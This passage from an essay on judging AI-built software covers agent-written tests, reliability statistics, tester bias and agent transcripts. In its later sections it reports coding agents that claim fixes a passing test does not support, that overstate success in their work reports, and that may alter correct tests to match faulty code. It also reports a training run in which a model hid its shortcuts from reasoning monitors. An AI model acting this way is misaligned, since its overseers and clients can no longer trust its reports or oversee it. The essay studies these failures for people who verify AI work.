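They also followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through the later history of the three projects, putting the same fault back into each new version. Between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault at the end. Almost all the others dropped out because someone had rewritten the faulty lines, and only seven came to detect the fault. The tests persisted partly because the simulation included no review of them. But the projects' own tests would not have helped much either, since they caught the fault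 at some point in the later history in 36% of cases in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

The faults were artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious, so the exact rates may differ for faults that builders really make. They may also differ for models stronger than Haiku 4.5.

### Writing the tests first

Test-driven development is an older practice that keeps a test's expected values from being taken from the code it checks. A programmer writes a test for behaviour that doesn't exist yet, watches it fail, writes just enough code to make it pass, and then tidies up the code. Some agents now follow a similar order. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes one that must submit a set of tests before it writes any of the function, so it has to decide first what the function should do.

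Writing tests first keeps them from copying the code's mistakes only if the model doesn't change them later. In *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) note that TDD-Agent may revise both its tests and its code later. Such an agent could write a correct test for day 30, see it fail, and wrongly change the test to match the code. Writing tests first also doesn't correct a misread requirement. If the model takes "more than 30 days" to include day 30, it will expect a fee of 10 whether it writes the test first or last.

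*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Mathews and Nagappan that models write better code when they are given tests along with the problem, but it warns of circular validation when the same model writes both the code and the tests.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents write tests from a detailed specification, with no code to copy. The researchers asked agents for complete test suites for 165 command-line programs. For each program, they had prepared an average of 74 faulty versions, each of which broke one requirement. They ignored any test that failed on the correct program.

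Claude Opus 5's test suites caught 55.5% of the faulty versions and GPT-6 Astra's caught 50.1%, while the other four agents' suites each caught less than 40%. The agents were much better at building the programs than at testing them. From the same specifications, Opus 5 and Astra wrote programs that passed about 92% and 93% of the reference tests.

The suites missed faults mainly because they left cases out. For example, the specification for a code-searching tool said that a command accepts several files. A faulty version ignored the second file, and GPT-5.6 Sol missed this because its test supplied only one. Wrong expected values were a smaller problem, since 96% of the tests by Opus 5 and 94% of those by Astra passed on the correct program. Letting Sol run the correct program while it wrote its tests raised its score only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

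If a fault has a 44.5% chance of getting past Opus 5's suite, a pass lowers the chance of a fault from 50% to about 31%. That is better than 43%, but it probably overstates how well a builder's own tests catch faults. The agent may have understood the requirements that the planted faults broke, whereas a builder that misreads a requirement is likely to get both the code and the test wrong. Most projects also lack such a good specification. On 30 of the programs, Sol's score fell from 25.5% to 4.0% when it worked from the project's official documentation instead. However, the researchers designed the faults to be narrow, so the agents might catch more of the faults that occur in practice.

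### Is it enough to watch a test fail?

A test that has never failed may be unable to fail. An easy way to check is to run it on the program without the new code, but Liang and colleagues point out that the reason for the failure matters. A test also fails if it contains a typing error or needs a missing file, so the failure is informative only if the missing behaviour causes it.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a software-repair agent that ran its own test on the code with and without its patch. A test that passed on both earned no credit. The agent was evaluated on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that check whether a repair works. It solved 52.8% of the problems, compared with 46.8% for an agent that made eight separate attempts at each, and took about half as many steps. It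 also searched more widely for places to edit, so the gain can't all be attributed to checking that the test failed without the patch. An agent that simply rechecked its own work several times solved only 36.8%.

Checking that new tests fail on the old code weeds out tests that pass on both the old code and the new, but not tests that expect the wrong new behaviour. Charoosaei and colleagues ran their fault-enforcing tests on the code from before the pull request and found that 99.8% of the comparable ones asserted behaviour that had not existed before, so the check would have accepted them.

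Even a project's official test can fail before a repair, pass afterwards and miss the fault. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, traced such a case in Django, a popular framework for building websites. Programs often hold text in memory for a moment before sending it to the screen, and flushing sends it immediately. Django has a wrapper around its output, and calling `flush()` on the wrapper did nothing. The official test for the repair does the following:

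1. It writes "Working..." to the wrapper.
2. It calls `flush()` on the wrapper.
3. It writes "OK".
4. It checks that the underlying output has received a flush at some point.

Qwen3-Coder-30B changed the wrapper so that every write caused a flush, but left `flush()` doing nothing. The test passed because of the two writes, and the model reported the problem as fixed. Gao then cleared the record of flushes after a write and called `flush()` again, and nothing reached the underlying output.

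A user might never notice that the patch didn't properly repair `flush()`, because each write now sends its text out at once. But the patch also caused an error when writing to output objects that have no flush operation, which had worked before. Another model, Devstral Small 2, repaired `flush()` properly and got the same result on the official test. This is one patch for one problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

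### Do agents' own tests improve their work?

Writing tests might help a builder write better code, even if those tests are weak evidence for a client. The evidence for this is mixed. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts at the SWE-bench Verified problems. GPT-5.2 created test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Other differences between the models could explain this gap, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models and compared each model's results with and without the change.

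| Model | Change in instructions | Problems solved before | Problems solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but a modest benefit from testing is still possible. Both models that had to stop writing tests solved slightly fewer problems, and for Kimi the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Kimi also used about half as many input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) without the tests. All the agents could still run the projects' existing tests, which may have done much of the checking.

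The test files served more to explore the code than to check it. For each problem, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that printed a value and only 5 that compared a value with an expected one. Printing a value helps an agent see what the code is doing, but the test doesn't fail because a printed value is wrong. A client who counts test files could easily mistake exploration for verification.

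Tests with wrong expected outputs can make the code worse. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had older models write ten tests for each exercise and then revise their programs when a test failed. On HumanEval, about 89% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's expected outputs were right, but only 57% of its test suites had no wrong outputs. After it revised its programs in response to detailed failure messages, the share that passed the exercise's basic tests fell from 94.5% to 87.2%. With correct tests, the same procedure raised that share to 97.6%.

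If the mistakes had been distributed at random, only about a third of the suites would have had none. The actual figure was higher, so the wrong values tended to cluster on the same exercises. A misread specification would cause this, but so would a difficult exercise.

Imperfect tests can still help if the agent uses them well. *REAgent* (2026) reports that a considerable share of the tests its software-repair agent generated were wrong, but that the tests still substantially improved the agent's repairs.

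### Guarding against later changes

The builder's tests are most useful for checking future versions of the program. If the invoicing service handles retried payments correctly today, a test that records this behaviour will fail when a later change breaks it, no matter who wrote the test. The developer will probably ask the model for many more changes, and 600 tests could catch a lot of accidental damage.

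Keeping only tests that pass on the current code can be reasonable before refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. *AI-Assisted Unit Test Writing and Test-Driven Code Refactoring* (2026) describes a project that did this. Nobody reviewed the generated code during development. If a test failed on the existing program, the model had a few attempts to fix the test and deleted it if they failed. The remaining tests could show whether the refactored program still behaved like the old one, including any faults the old one had.

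A test that enforces a fault prevents change just as well as a correct test does. When someone corrects the late fee, the test will fail, and someone will have to decide whether the code or the test is wrong. If the developer has told the model to keep all tests passing, the model may put the fault back.

The developer can reduce this risk by checking the expected values against the specification instead of the program's output, at least in tests about money and access to documents. In the late-fee test, this means comparing one number with one sentence in the specification. Liang and colleagues suggest recording who chose a test's input, who decided the expected output, and what confirmed that the output was right. For most of the 600 tests, the developer would have to record that the model chose both the input and the expected output, and that nothing confirmed the output was right.

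## How much does a developer's own testing effort show?

The developer of the invoicing service has also run a real business on it for six weeks. Unlike the 600 tests, this use involved real clients and a real bank, and the model didn't choose what counted as a right answer. But the program could have been idle for most of the six weeks. To use this as evidence, the client needs to know how many chances the program had to fail.

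### Counting trials instead of weeks

Treat each payment as a trial, and let p be the probability that a trial fails. One trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If there were no failures, the client can ask how large p would have to be for such a clean record to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

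The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 payments without a failure, the client can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. After 30,000, the limit on p falls to 0.01%. The 95% means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of processing that many payments without a failure. The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero.

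A limit of 1% is not very reassuring for payments. If the service handled 5,000 payments a month, an average of 50 could go wrong each month without contradicting the developer's record.

The same reasoning works for time. If failures come at random and at a constant rate, six clean weeks rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above one failure every two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, put the question differently and asked how long a program will keep working. For an observer with no other information, they calculate that

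Pr(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time the program has already run without failing. After six good weeks, the service has an even chance of another six, and about a 10% chance of getting through the next year. A client who had good reasons to trust the program beforehand could be more optimistic.

### What the bound assumes

The trials have to resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program has no single reliability, because the same operating system can fail much more often at one site than at another. Suppose all 300 of the developer's payments were in one currency, but 5% of the client's will be in others. The trials put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for the familiar currency but provide no evidence about the others. If every payment in those other currencies failed, the overall rate could be as high as 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or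 about 6%. Testing another 29,700 payments in the familiar currency would only lower that bound to about 5%.

Rare situations have the same problem. If three of the 300 payments timed out and the retry worked each time, then n for timeouts is 3, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the retry's failure rate.

The bound also assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. An invoice with a wrongly added late fee looks like any other invoice, and a client may pay it. If the developer would notice only half of all failures, the bound doubles, to 2% for 300 trials. The trials give no bound for a kind of failure that nobody would notice.

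Finally, the program must not have changed since the trials. This is a serious problem with a coding agent, which may rewrite several files to satisfy one small request. Three hundred payments in six weeks is about seven a day. If the agent last rewrote the payment code three days ago, the current version has handled about 21 payments, and the limit is 13%.

There is good reason to discard the earlier payments even if the rewrite fixed a fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and that the only way to regain confidence seems to be a long run in which the fix causes no failure. Earlier trials can still count if the change could not have affected payments, as when the agent corrects a spelling mistake on the help page. Showing this for a larger change requires knowing how the parts of the program interact, which is hard for a developer who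 hasn't read the code. It is easier to stop making changes for a few weeks and count trials from the last change.

### Testing and fixing for longer

"I tested this for weeks" often means the developer found problems, had the model fix them and carried on. This usually improves the program, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a military-style command and control system whose programmers tried to repair each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

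The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, which leaves the ones that rarely do. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. No developer would find one of those by trying the program for six weeks. Any single fault of this kind hardly matters, but a program may contain many of them, and thousands of customers can accumulate 5,000 years of use fairly quickly.

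For the most critical software, testing by use cannot provide enough evidence. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini report that this still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. By their formula, software must run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure in testing to have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure. Using 3 ÷ n, 95% confidence that the software meets the requirement would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

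Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every ten billion hours. With one copy running, testers would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

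Butler and Finelli also examined whether the history of past fixes could shorten the wait. Reliability growth models use the improvement after each fix to predict the reliability of the latest version. They fitted one to data from six experimental programs and extended the trend to the target. In one program, reaching the target would require removing 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In the other five, finding the last one would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

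Programs that handle few inputs and run quickly take less time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same target would take 1.32 years. At that speed, 30,000 simulated payments would take 50 minutes. Somebody would still have to make the payments realistic and check whether each result was right, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it.

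Even the 0.01% limit that 30,000 clean trials provide is a demanding standard. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than 0.01% of demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for its most critical systems, but acknowledges that very high reliability is still hard to demonstrate that way.

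A developer's record on other projects provides limited evidence that a new program is correct. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n attempts, an observer with no other information should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten sound programs in a row, the eleventh would have a 92% chance of being sound. This assumes that the developer knows the first ten were sound and that the new project resembles them. The second assumption is doubtful if the developer has since switched to a different model.

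### Which cases do people try?

When people test a program deliberately, they tend to choose cases that confirm it works. In two experiments reported in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994), testers with different levels of expertise mostly tried what the specification said the program should do. For the invoicing service, such a tester would send an invoice and pay it, but might never press the pay button twice or enter a negative amount.

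In a follow-up study, *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing* (1994), Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. The bias appeared in every condition. Greater expertise and more complete specifications reduced it, while errors in the program sometimes made it stronger. They also asked testers to think aloud, and concluded that the specification drives the ideas people test.

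In *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, Salman, Turhan and colleagues ran three replications of an experiment on whether time pressure worsens confirmation bias. They found that it did not significantly increase confirmatory testing, according to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of pathologists that reviews this research. If so, a developer who takes more time will not necessarily try a wider range of cases. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of the field, cites two studies that link confirmation bias to more defects in released software.

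Asking a model to design the tests may not help. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* reports preliminary evidence of the same confirmation bias in GPT-4, now an old model. A README written by the builder could add to the problem, because it lists what the program is supposed to do and so encourages tests that confirm the program does it. The client should also try things the README does not mention.

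These experiments concern tests that people design, so they apply less to the six weeks of business use. Real clients do unexpected things and aren't trying to confirm that the program works. However, the developer learns which actions cause trouble and may start avoiding them without noticing.

### Do developers know how much they test?

Developers' own estimates of their testing can be far off. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) used a plugin to record how 2,443 software engineers worked in their code editors over two and a half years. On average, developers had estimated that 49% of the time they spent reading and writing code went to tests rather than the program itself, but the recorded share was 28%. Students in an earlier study spent 9% of their time on tests and overestimated that share by a factor of three.

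Of the projects whose developers said they had tests of a standard kind, 57% showed no sign of anyone opening, editing or running one. Some of these developers had sent very little data, and the share was 27% in a sample that corrected for this.

Users of one editor, Android Studio, underestimated the time they spent on tests, although the researchers had data on only 20 such projects. Developers gave their estimates when they registered a project, so some of the error may come from poor forecasting rather than poor memory. The plugin could not record anyone trying out the program by hand, which is probably what the developer of the invoicing service means by testing, and the study predates coding agents. For these reasons, the study can't show how much to subtract from a claim of six weeks. It is still a good reason to ask for records, which a payment service keeps anyway. A list of dated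 payments, together with the date of the last change to the code, would give the client the n for the formula.

### How people who build with models test

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "vibe coding" in 2025 for building software by describing what one wants to a model, without necessarily understanding the code. According to a widely repeated statistic, 36% of people who work this way skip quality assurance, and 10% delegate it to the model that wrote the code. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) gives both figures as shares of practitioners, and *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026), a literature review, gives the 36% figure the same way.

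The figures come from *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) and are shares of passages, not of people. The researchers collected 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources, and extracted 518 passages about what people did or thought, 132 of which were about quality assurance.

| What the passage describes | Passages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping quality assurance | 48 | 36% |
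| Testing or editing by hand | 38 | 29% |
| Trusting the code without checking | 24 | 18% |
| Handing the checks back to the AI | 13 | 10% |
| Other practices | 9 | 7% |

One article could supply several passages, and some passages were a journalist's comments about other people. The researchers also chose sources that showed signs of vibe coding, which they defined partly by minimal testing or review, and excluded accounts of experienced developers who checked the code critically. A collection chosen this way will contain many accounts of skipped checks. The paper sometimes words its percentages as shares of people, so it is understandable that readers take them that way.

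The same researchers later ran a survey, which is better suited to the question. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) questioned 162 people who build software with models, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never check were non-developers. Yet the typical respondent in each group agreed with the statement "I test or review AI-generated code carefully before using it."

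The groups differed more in what they did when something broke. Non-developers were more likely than professionals to ask the model for another attempt instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Experience coding without AI seemed to matter more than job title. Once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how people used the tools and how much they coded on their own, the three groups no longer differed significantly, but people who coded more without AI still checked more often.

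These are self-reports, and people may overstate how carefully they test, as Beller's developers did. Of the 96 respondents whose answers the researchers could compare, 25 even gave a different level of programming experience four weeks later. "Checking" could also mean anything from reading every line to running the program once. The survey suggests that most people who build with models do some checking, but it doesn't show how many faults they find.

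### What the developer's effort does supply

A developer who runs a business on the service knows what it is for, and can check the total on an invoice against the agreed price and the bank statement, neither of which came from the model. This makes the developer a better oracle than the builder's tests, at least for the invoices the developer looks at closely.

Using the software can also reveal that a feature is missing or useless even though every test passes. Roy describes a case where 38 tests passed while the feature they covered failed completely. Roy considers the most important discoveries to be things "obviously missing", meaning any competent user would expect them to work. In that project an AI agent played the user and found, among other things, a spending limit that blocked every transaction on one payment network. An agent can find problems like this from a description of the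 product.

Descriptions of software can omit some needs, such as an accountant's need to read a freelancer's documents. A tester working from the specification would have confirmed that the accountant could not get in. The developer would discover the mistake at the first tax return, when the accountant asked for the invoices. Six weeks of real work can therefore help close the requirement gap, but only for needs that come up in those weeks and in that business. A client in another country, for example, may have different tax rules.

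These discoveries are more useful if the developer adds them to the specification. Each one then gives a verifier something to test, and evidence from Leventhal and colleagues suggests that it also makes testers somewhat less likely to try only the obvious cases. The payment records show how often clients pay late, pay in part or lose their connection, so a verifier who wants to simulate 30,000 realistic payments can use those frequencies instead of guessing them.

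## What does a shared transcript show?

The developer of the invoicing service has also published the transcript of every session with the model. A transcript lists, in order, the developer's prompts, the model's messages, and each tool call (such as a command or a file edit) with its output. Some also include the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The tool outputs are usually the best evidence because they come from the software that ran, not from the model.

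In the late-fee example, the transcript would show the model writing the function, adding a test that expects a fee on day 30, and running the test, which passes. The client could see that the test ran without relying on the builder's word. But a transcript with a correct test would look much the same, so the client would find the mistake only by comparing the expected fee with the specification.

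| Question | Does a complete transcript settle it? |
|---|---|
| Did the builder run the test? | Yes. It contains the command and the output. |
| On which version of the code? | Usually. The reader can see which edits came before the run and which came after. |
| What did the test print? | Yes, unless the builder cut the output short. |
| Which files did the builder open? | Yes, from the calls that read or searched files. |
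| Was the expected value right? | No, though it may show where the value came from. |
| Was the specification right? | No. It shows what the developer asked for, which may not be what clients need. |
| What did nobody try? | No. It shows what the builder tried, and the reader has to think of the rest. |

Even the questions marked "yes" need careful reading. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), a paper on overseeing long agent runs, accepts part of a record as evidence for a claim only if that part and the claim agree on key points. These include whether the agent planned an action or carried it out, and whether it only claimed to have verified something or did verify it.

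A test command can also run without executing any tests. In one of Gao's experiments, Devstral Small 2 introduced a mistake into a Django function that the test runner uses to start up. The runner crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests, but the model reported the problem as fixed. The error was visible in the output, but output can also be misleading. When Gao removed a program that a testing script needed, the script could still end by printing that all tests were clean. A transcript would include that line even though no test had run.

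### How often do reports go beyond the record?

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared coding agents' reports with transcripts from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers agreed to log while working on public projects. To find clear cases, they looked for exchanges in which a user challenged a claim in a report and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They found 395 such claims, but for 56 of them (14%) the records did not show the state of the work well enough to identify what was wrong. They sorted the other 339 into four categories.

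| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to the wrong place. The pull request received them only after the user questioned the report. |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent displayed only a summary line from a code checker and reported "All clean", but the checker can print that line even when it finds errors. |
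| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent blamed a missing message on a tool's trial mode, but the user had a trial run that printed the message. |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that its fix was live and healthy, but the health check belonged to the previous version. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims fall into two categories.

Many of the overstated claims came after the agent had done real work. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a mock client, a stand-in for the program the plugin was meant to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it should start normally. When the user next tried it, the plugin hung. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have said that the mock test succeeded but that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

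The four shares describe problems that users noticed and agents admitted, so unnoticed problems may be distributed differently. To measure how common unfaithful claims are, the researchers took a separate random sample of 500 sessions, which yielded 435 work reports. One researcher compared each report with the earlier part of its transcript, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

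"Unfaithful" is broader than "overclaim" because it covers claims that go beyond the record as well as claims that the record contradicts. The researchers did not call a claim unfaithful just because nobody had tested it. They caution that the figure describes their sample and may not hold for all of SWE-chat. The developers in it were early adopters, and their sessions date from early 2026 and mostly involved Claude models, so the rate for current models could be quite different.

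*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, counts only the problems that developers complained about. It used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including SWE-chat, for moments when a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. Of the 16,118 episodes kept, 22.6% involved an agent misreporting its own work. The overall rate of problems fell over time, but misreporting made up a growing share.

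This method misses a problem if the developer believes a false report or repairs the code without mentioning it. A session without complaints could therefore mean that the builder did well or that the developer never checked. Transcripts in which the developer of the invoicing service is always satisfied give the client little assurance that the code is correct.

### Can a model check the transcript?

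Yang and colleagues built a detector that reads a report together with the transcript up to that point. It uses GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the four categories. For each checkable claim, it looks for the relevant part of the transcript, checks whether the transcript supports the claim, and quotes its evidence. On 2,356 claims they had labelled themselves, the researchers compared the detector with the same model given a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims.

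| | Detector | One-sentence request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |

In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code had a "Load more" button instead. The detector flagged this error, which the simple request missed. But the detector also rejected a claim that installing some packages had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted that claim because the installation had succeeded and normally creates the file.

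At these rates, a claim that raises no alarm is about 7.5 times as likely to come from the faithful group as from the unfaithful one (0.978 ÷ 0.130). A reader who started at even odds would now put the chance that the claim is faithful at about 88%. However, the researchers labelled the claims from the same transcripts that the detector read, so the result shows only how well a report matches the record. The claim "I tested the fee on day 30, and the test passes" can be faithful even if the program is faulty.

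Gao examined a smaller step, in which a model reads the recorded result of a check and draws a conclusion from it. In one condition, a Qwen3 model reported the facts correctly in 40 of 50 responses. It gave the right verdict in 32 of those 40 and declined to give one in the other eight, even though the facts supported a verdict.

In a second study, Gao made 128 requests and received 122 usable verdicts, all correct. But 16 of those answers misreported facts, and another 11 had the facts right but claimed more than the check had established, leaving 95 that were right in every respect. A developer who scored the model only on its verdicts would have seen no errors and might have trusted explanations that were wrong. The studies covered only 13 and 9 groups of tasks, so the exact rates may not carry over to other work or to stronger models.

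*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) argues that keeping a transcript does not define which records count as evidence or when there is enough evidence for a verdict. It proposes that the model gather the evidence and that ordinary code with fixed rules decide both questions. The result is a certificate that someone else can check without rerunning the model. Somebody still has to write good rules, because a rule that accepts any passing test would accept the late-fee test.

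### Does the model's written reasoning explain what it did?

A builder's written reasoning can reveal shortcuts, such as a plan to change a test because the code keeps failing it. But the builder may have taken a shortcut even if the reasoning contains no sign of one.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who had monitored only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

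This was an accident in one training run, and the figures may not apply to other models. But a client usually doesn't know how the builder was trained, so they can't tell how much its reasoning leaves out.

Actions are harder to leave out of a transcript than reasoning is. A builder has to edit a test to weaken it, and it normally has to open a file or run a command that displays an existing solution to copy it. A complete transcript includes those tool calls whether or not the model mentions them. The reasoning is most useful for deciding where to look, and the client should check the tool calls even where the reasoning raises no suspicion.

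### Is the transcript genuine and complete?

A transcript is usually a text file that anyone with a copy can edit, so a developer could delete a failed test run without leaving an obvious gap. Some deletions are justified. SWE-chat was released with personal information and passwords removed, and the developer of a payment service should remove them from a transcript too. A visible marker at each deletion would help the client see where to ask questions.

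Commit hashes provide some protection. Git, the tool most programmers use to track changes, gives each saved version a hash, a long number calculated from the files, the commit message and the previous version's hash. Altering an old version changes its hash and all the later ones. If the transcript shows that 600 tests passed on a version with a given hash, the client can download that version, rerun the tests and compare the results.

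A hash doesn't prove when the work happened or that the session went as described. The developer could rewrite the history and calculate new hashes, and nobody could tell unless someone else had kept the old ones. A record held by a third party is therefore better evidence. For example, many projects use an outside service that downloads each new version, runs the tests and keeps the log. The developer can still choose weak tests, but inventing the results is much harder.

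Showing that nothing is missing is harder. Yang and colleagues note that sessions whose work the developer abandoned may have left no log in SWE-chat, so failures could be underrepresented. Failures are also underrepresented if a developer starts over several times and publishes only the best session.

Suppose a task is beyond the model, so every attempt leaves a serious fault, and each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a transcript with no visible problem. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one transcript looks clean is

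1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Suppose a model that can do the task always produces a clean transcript, and a model that can't do it produces one in 10% of attempts. A clean transcript from a single attempt then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the model being able to do the task. If the transcript is the best of five independent attempts, the ratio falls to about 2.4. The client would therefore need to know how many attempts there were, which the published transcript may not include.

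One remedy is to register every attempt before it starts. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) describes a system that does this for evaluations of agents. It issues tickets in advance and links signed receipts in a chain, so a missing result leaves a ticket unaccounted for and an altered receipt no longer fits the chain. The system was tested mainly on 1,392 existing records, with only a small new experiment for the advance tickets. It can't detect attempts run outside the system.

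### Would the prompts have revealed Cloudflare's mistakes?

In 2025, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, published a library that Claude had mostly written. The company was unusually open about this and included many of the prompts in the commit history. According to the README, security experts reviewed every line and compared the code with the relevant standards. Willison (2025) quotes Kenton Varda, who led the work, as estimating that it took a few days instead of weeks or months.

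The library helps websites offer OAuth, a standard way for a user to give one program limited access to an account on another. If a freelancer wanted an accounting app to read invoices from the invoicing service, it would work roughly like this:

1. The app sends the freelancer's browser to the service, with the app's identifier and a return address.
2. The service asks the freelancer for permission.
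3. The service sends the browser to the return address with a temporary code.
4. The app exchanges the code for a token, which works like a key to the invoices.

The service must check in step 1 that the return address belongs to the app. Otherwise, an attacker could substitute another address and receive the code. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (May 2025), a security advisory, reports that the library made this check only in step 4. An attacker could impersonate a user who had already approved the app, if the website approved repeat requests automatically and the user visited a malicious page. The author explained in the advisory that he had known the rule and thought about it a lot during the design, but then forgot to make sure the library included the check.

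OSV's *GHSA-qgp8-v765-qxx9* (2025), published the same day, concerns PKCE, a second layer of protection. The app makes up a secret, sends a scrambled version of it in step 1 and reveals the original in step 4. The service checks that the two match, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. In Cloudflare's library, an attacker could make the service skip this check. Cloudflare fixed both faults in version 0.0.5.

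Most readers would probably not have found either fault from the prompts. If the prompts never mentioned the return address, a reader would have had to know the rule to notice the omission. If they did mention it, a reader might have assumed that the code followed the rule, as the author apparently did. For PKCE, a session could have shown the library rejecting a wrong secret without including a request that avoided the comparison. Someone who knew OAuth could have found the missing address check by reading the code or sending one request with an unregistered address.

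Written records were more useful for decisions that Cloudflare made on purpose. In a May 2026 audit, MarisollieNULL, in *Read the Issue Tracker Before You Read the Source*, found two weaknesses after walking through the code:

- By default, the library allowed apps to send the PKCE secret unscrambled in step 1. A commit from February 2026 had added an option to forbid this but left it off.
- Apps use a refresh token to renew their access. Someone who stole one could keep using it indefinitely, because the library let apps reuse the previous token. A comment in the code acknowledged that this might violate the standard, and someone had reported the problem publicly in June 2025.

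MarisollieNULL spent ninety minutes confirming these findings, then discovered that five minutes of reading the public records would have revealed both. The records could show that Cloudflare knew about the risks, but not whether accepting them was wise. Counting official advisories would also have missed both findings, since GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Cloudflare/Workers-Oauth-Provider package* (2025) listed only the two faults from May 2025 as of July 2026.

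Ory's *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto* objects more broadly that experts must build a deep understanding of generated code, only for the next prompt to change it substantially. Ory sells competing software, so it has an interest in the argument. But the objection does point to the need for a reviewer who understands the current code, which a history of prompts can't supply.

The code has also changed since the early prompts. *Cloudflare splits the OAuth provider in two* (2026) describes version 1.0, released in October 2026, which lets a website issue tokens in one program and check them in another. A prompt from 2025 may explain why a line exists, but it provides little evidence of how the two programs work together.

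### How much does it cost to read one?

Transcripts are long. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions that contained more than 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 per session. If the invoicing service took 200 sessions of that length, its transcripts would contain nearly 12,000 tool calls, and the client would need about 100 hours to read them at 30 seconds per call.

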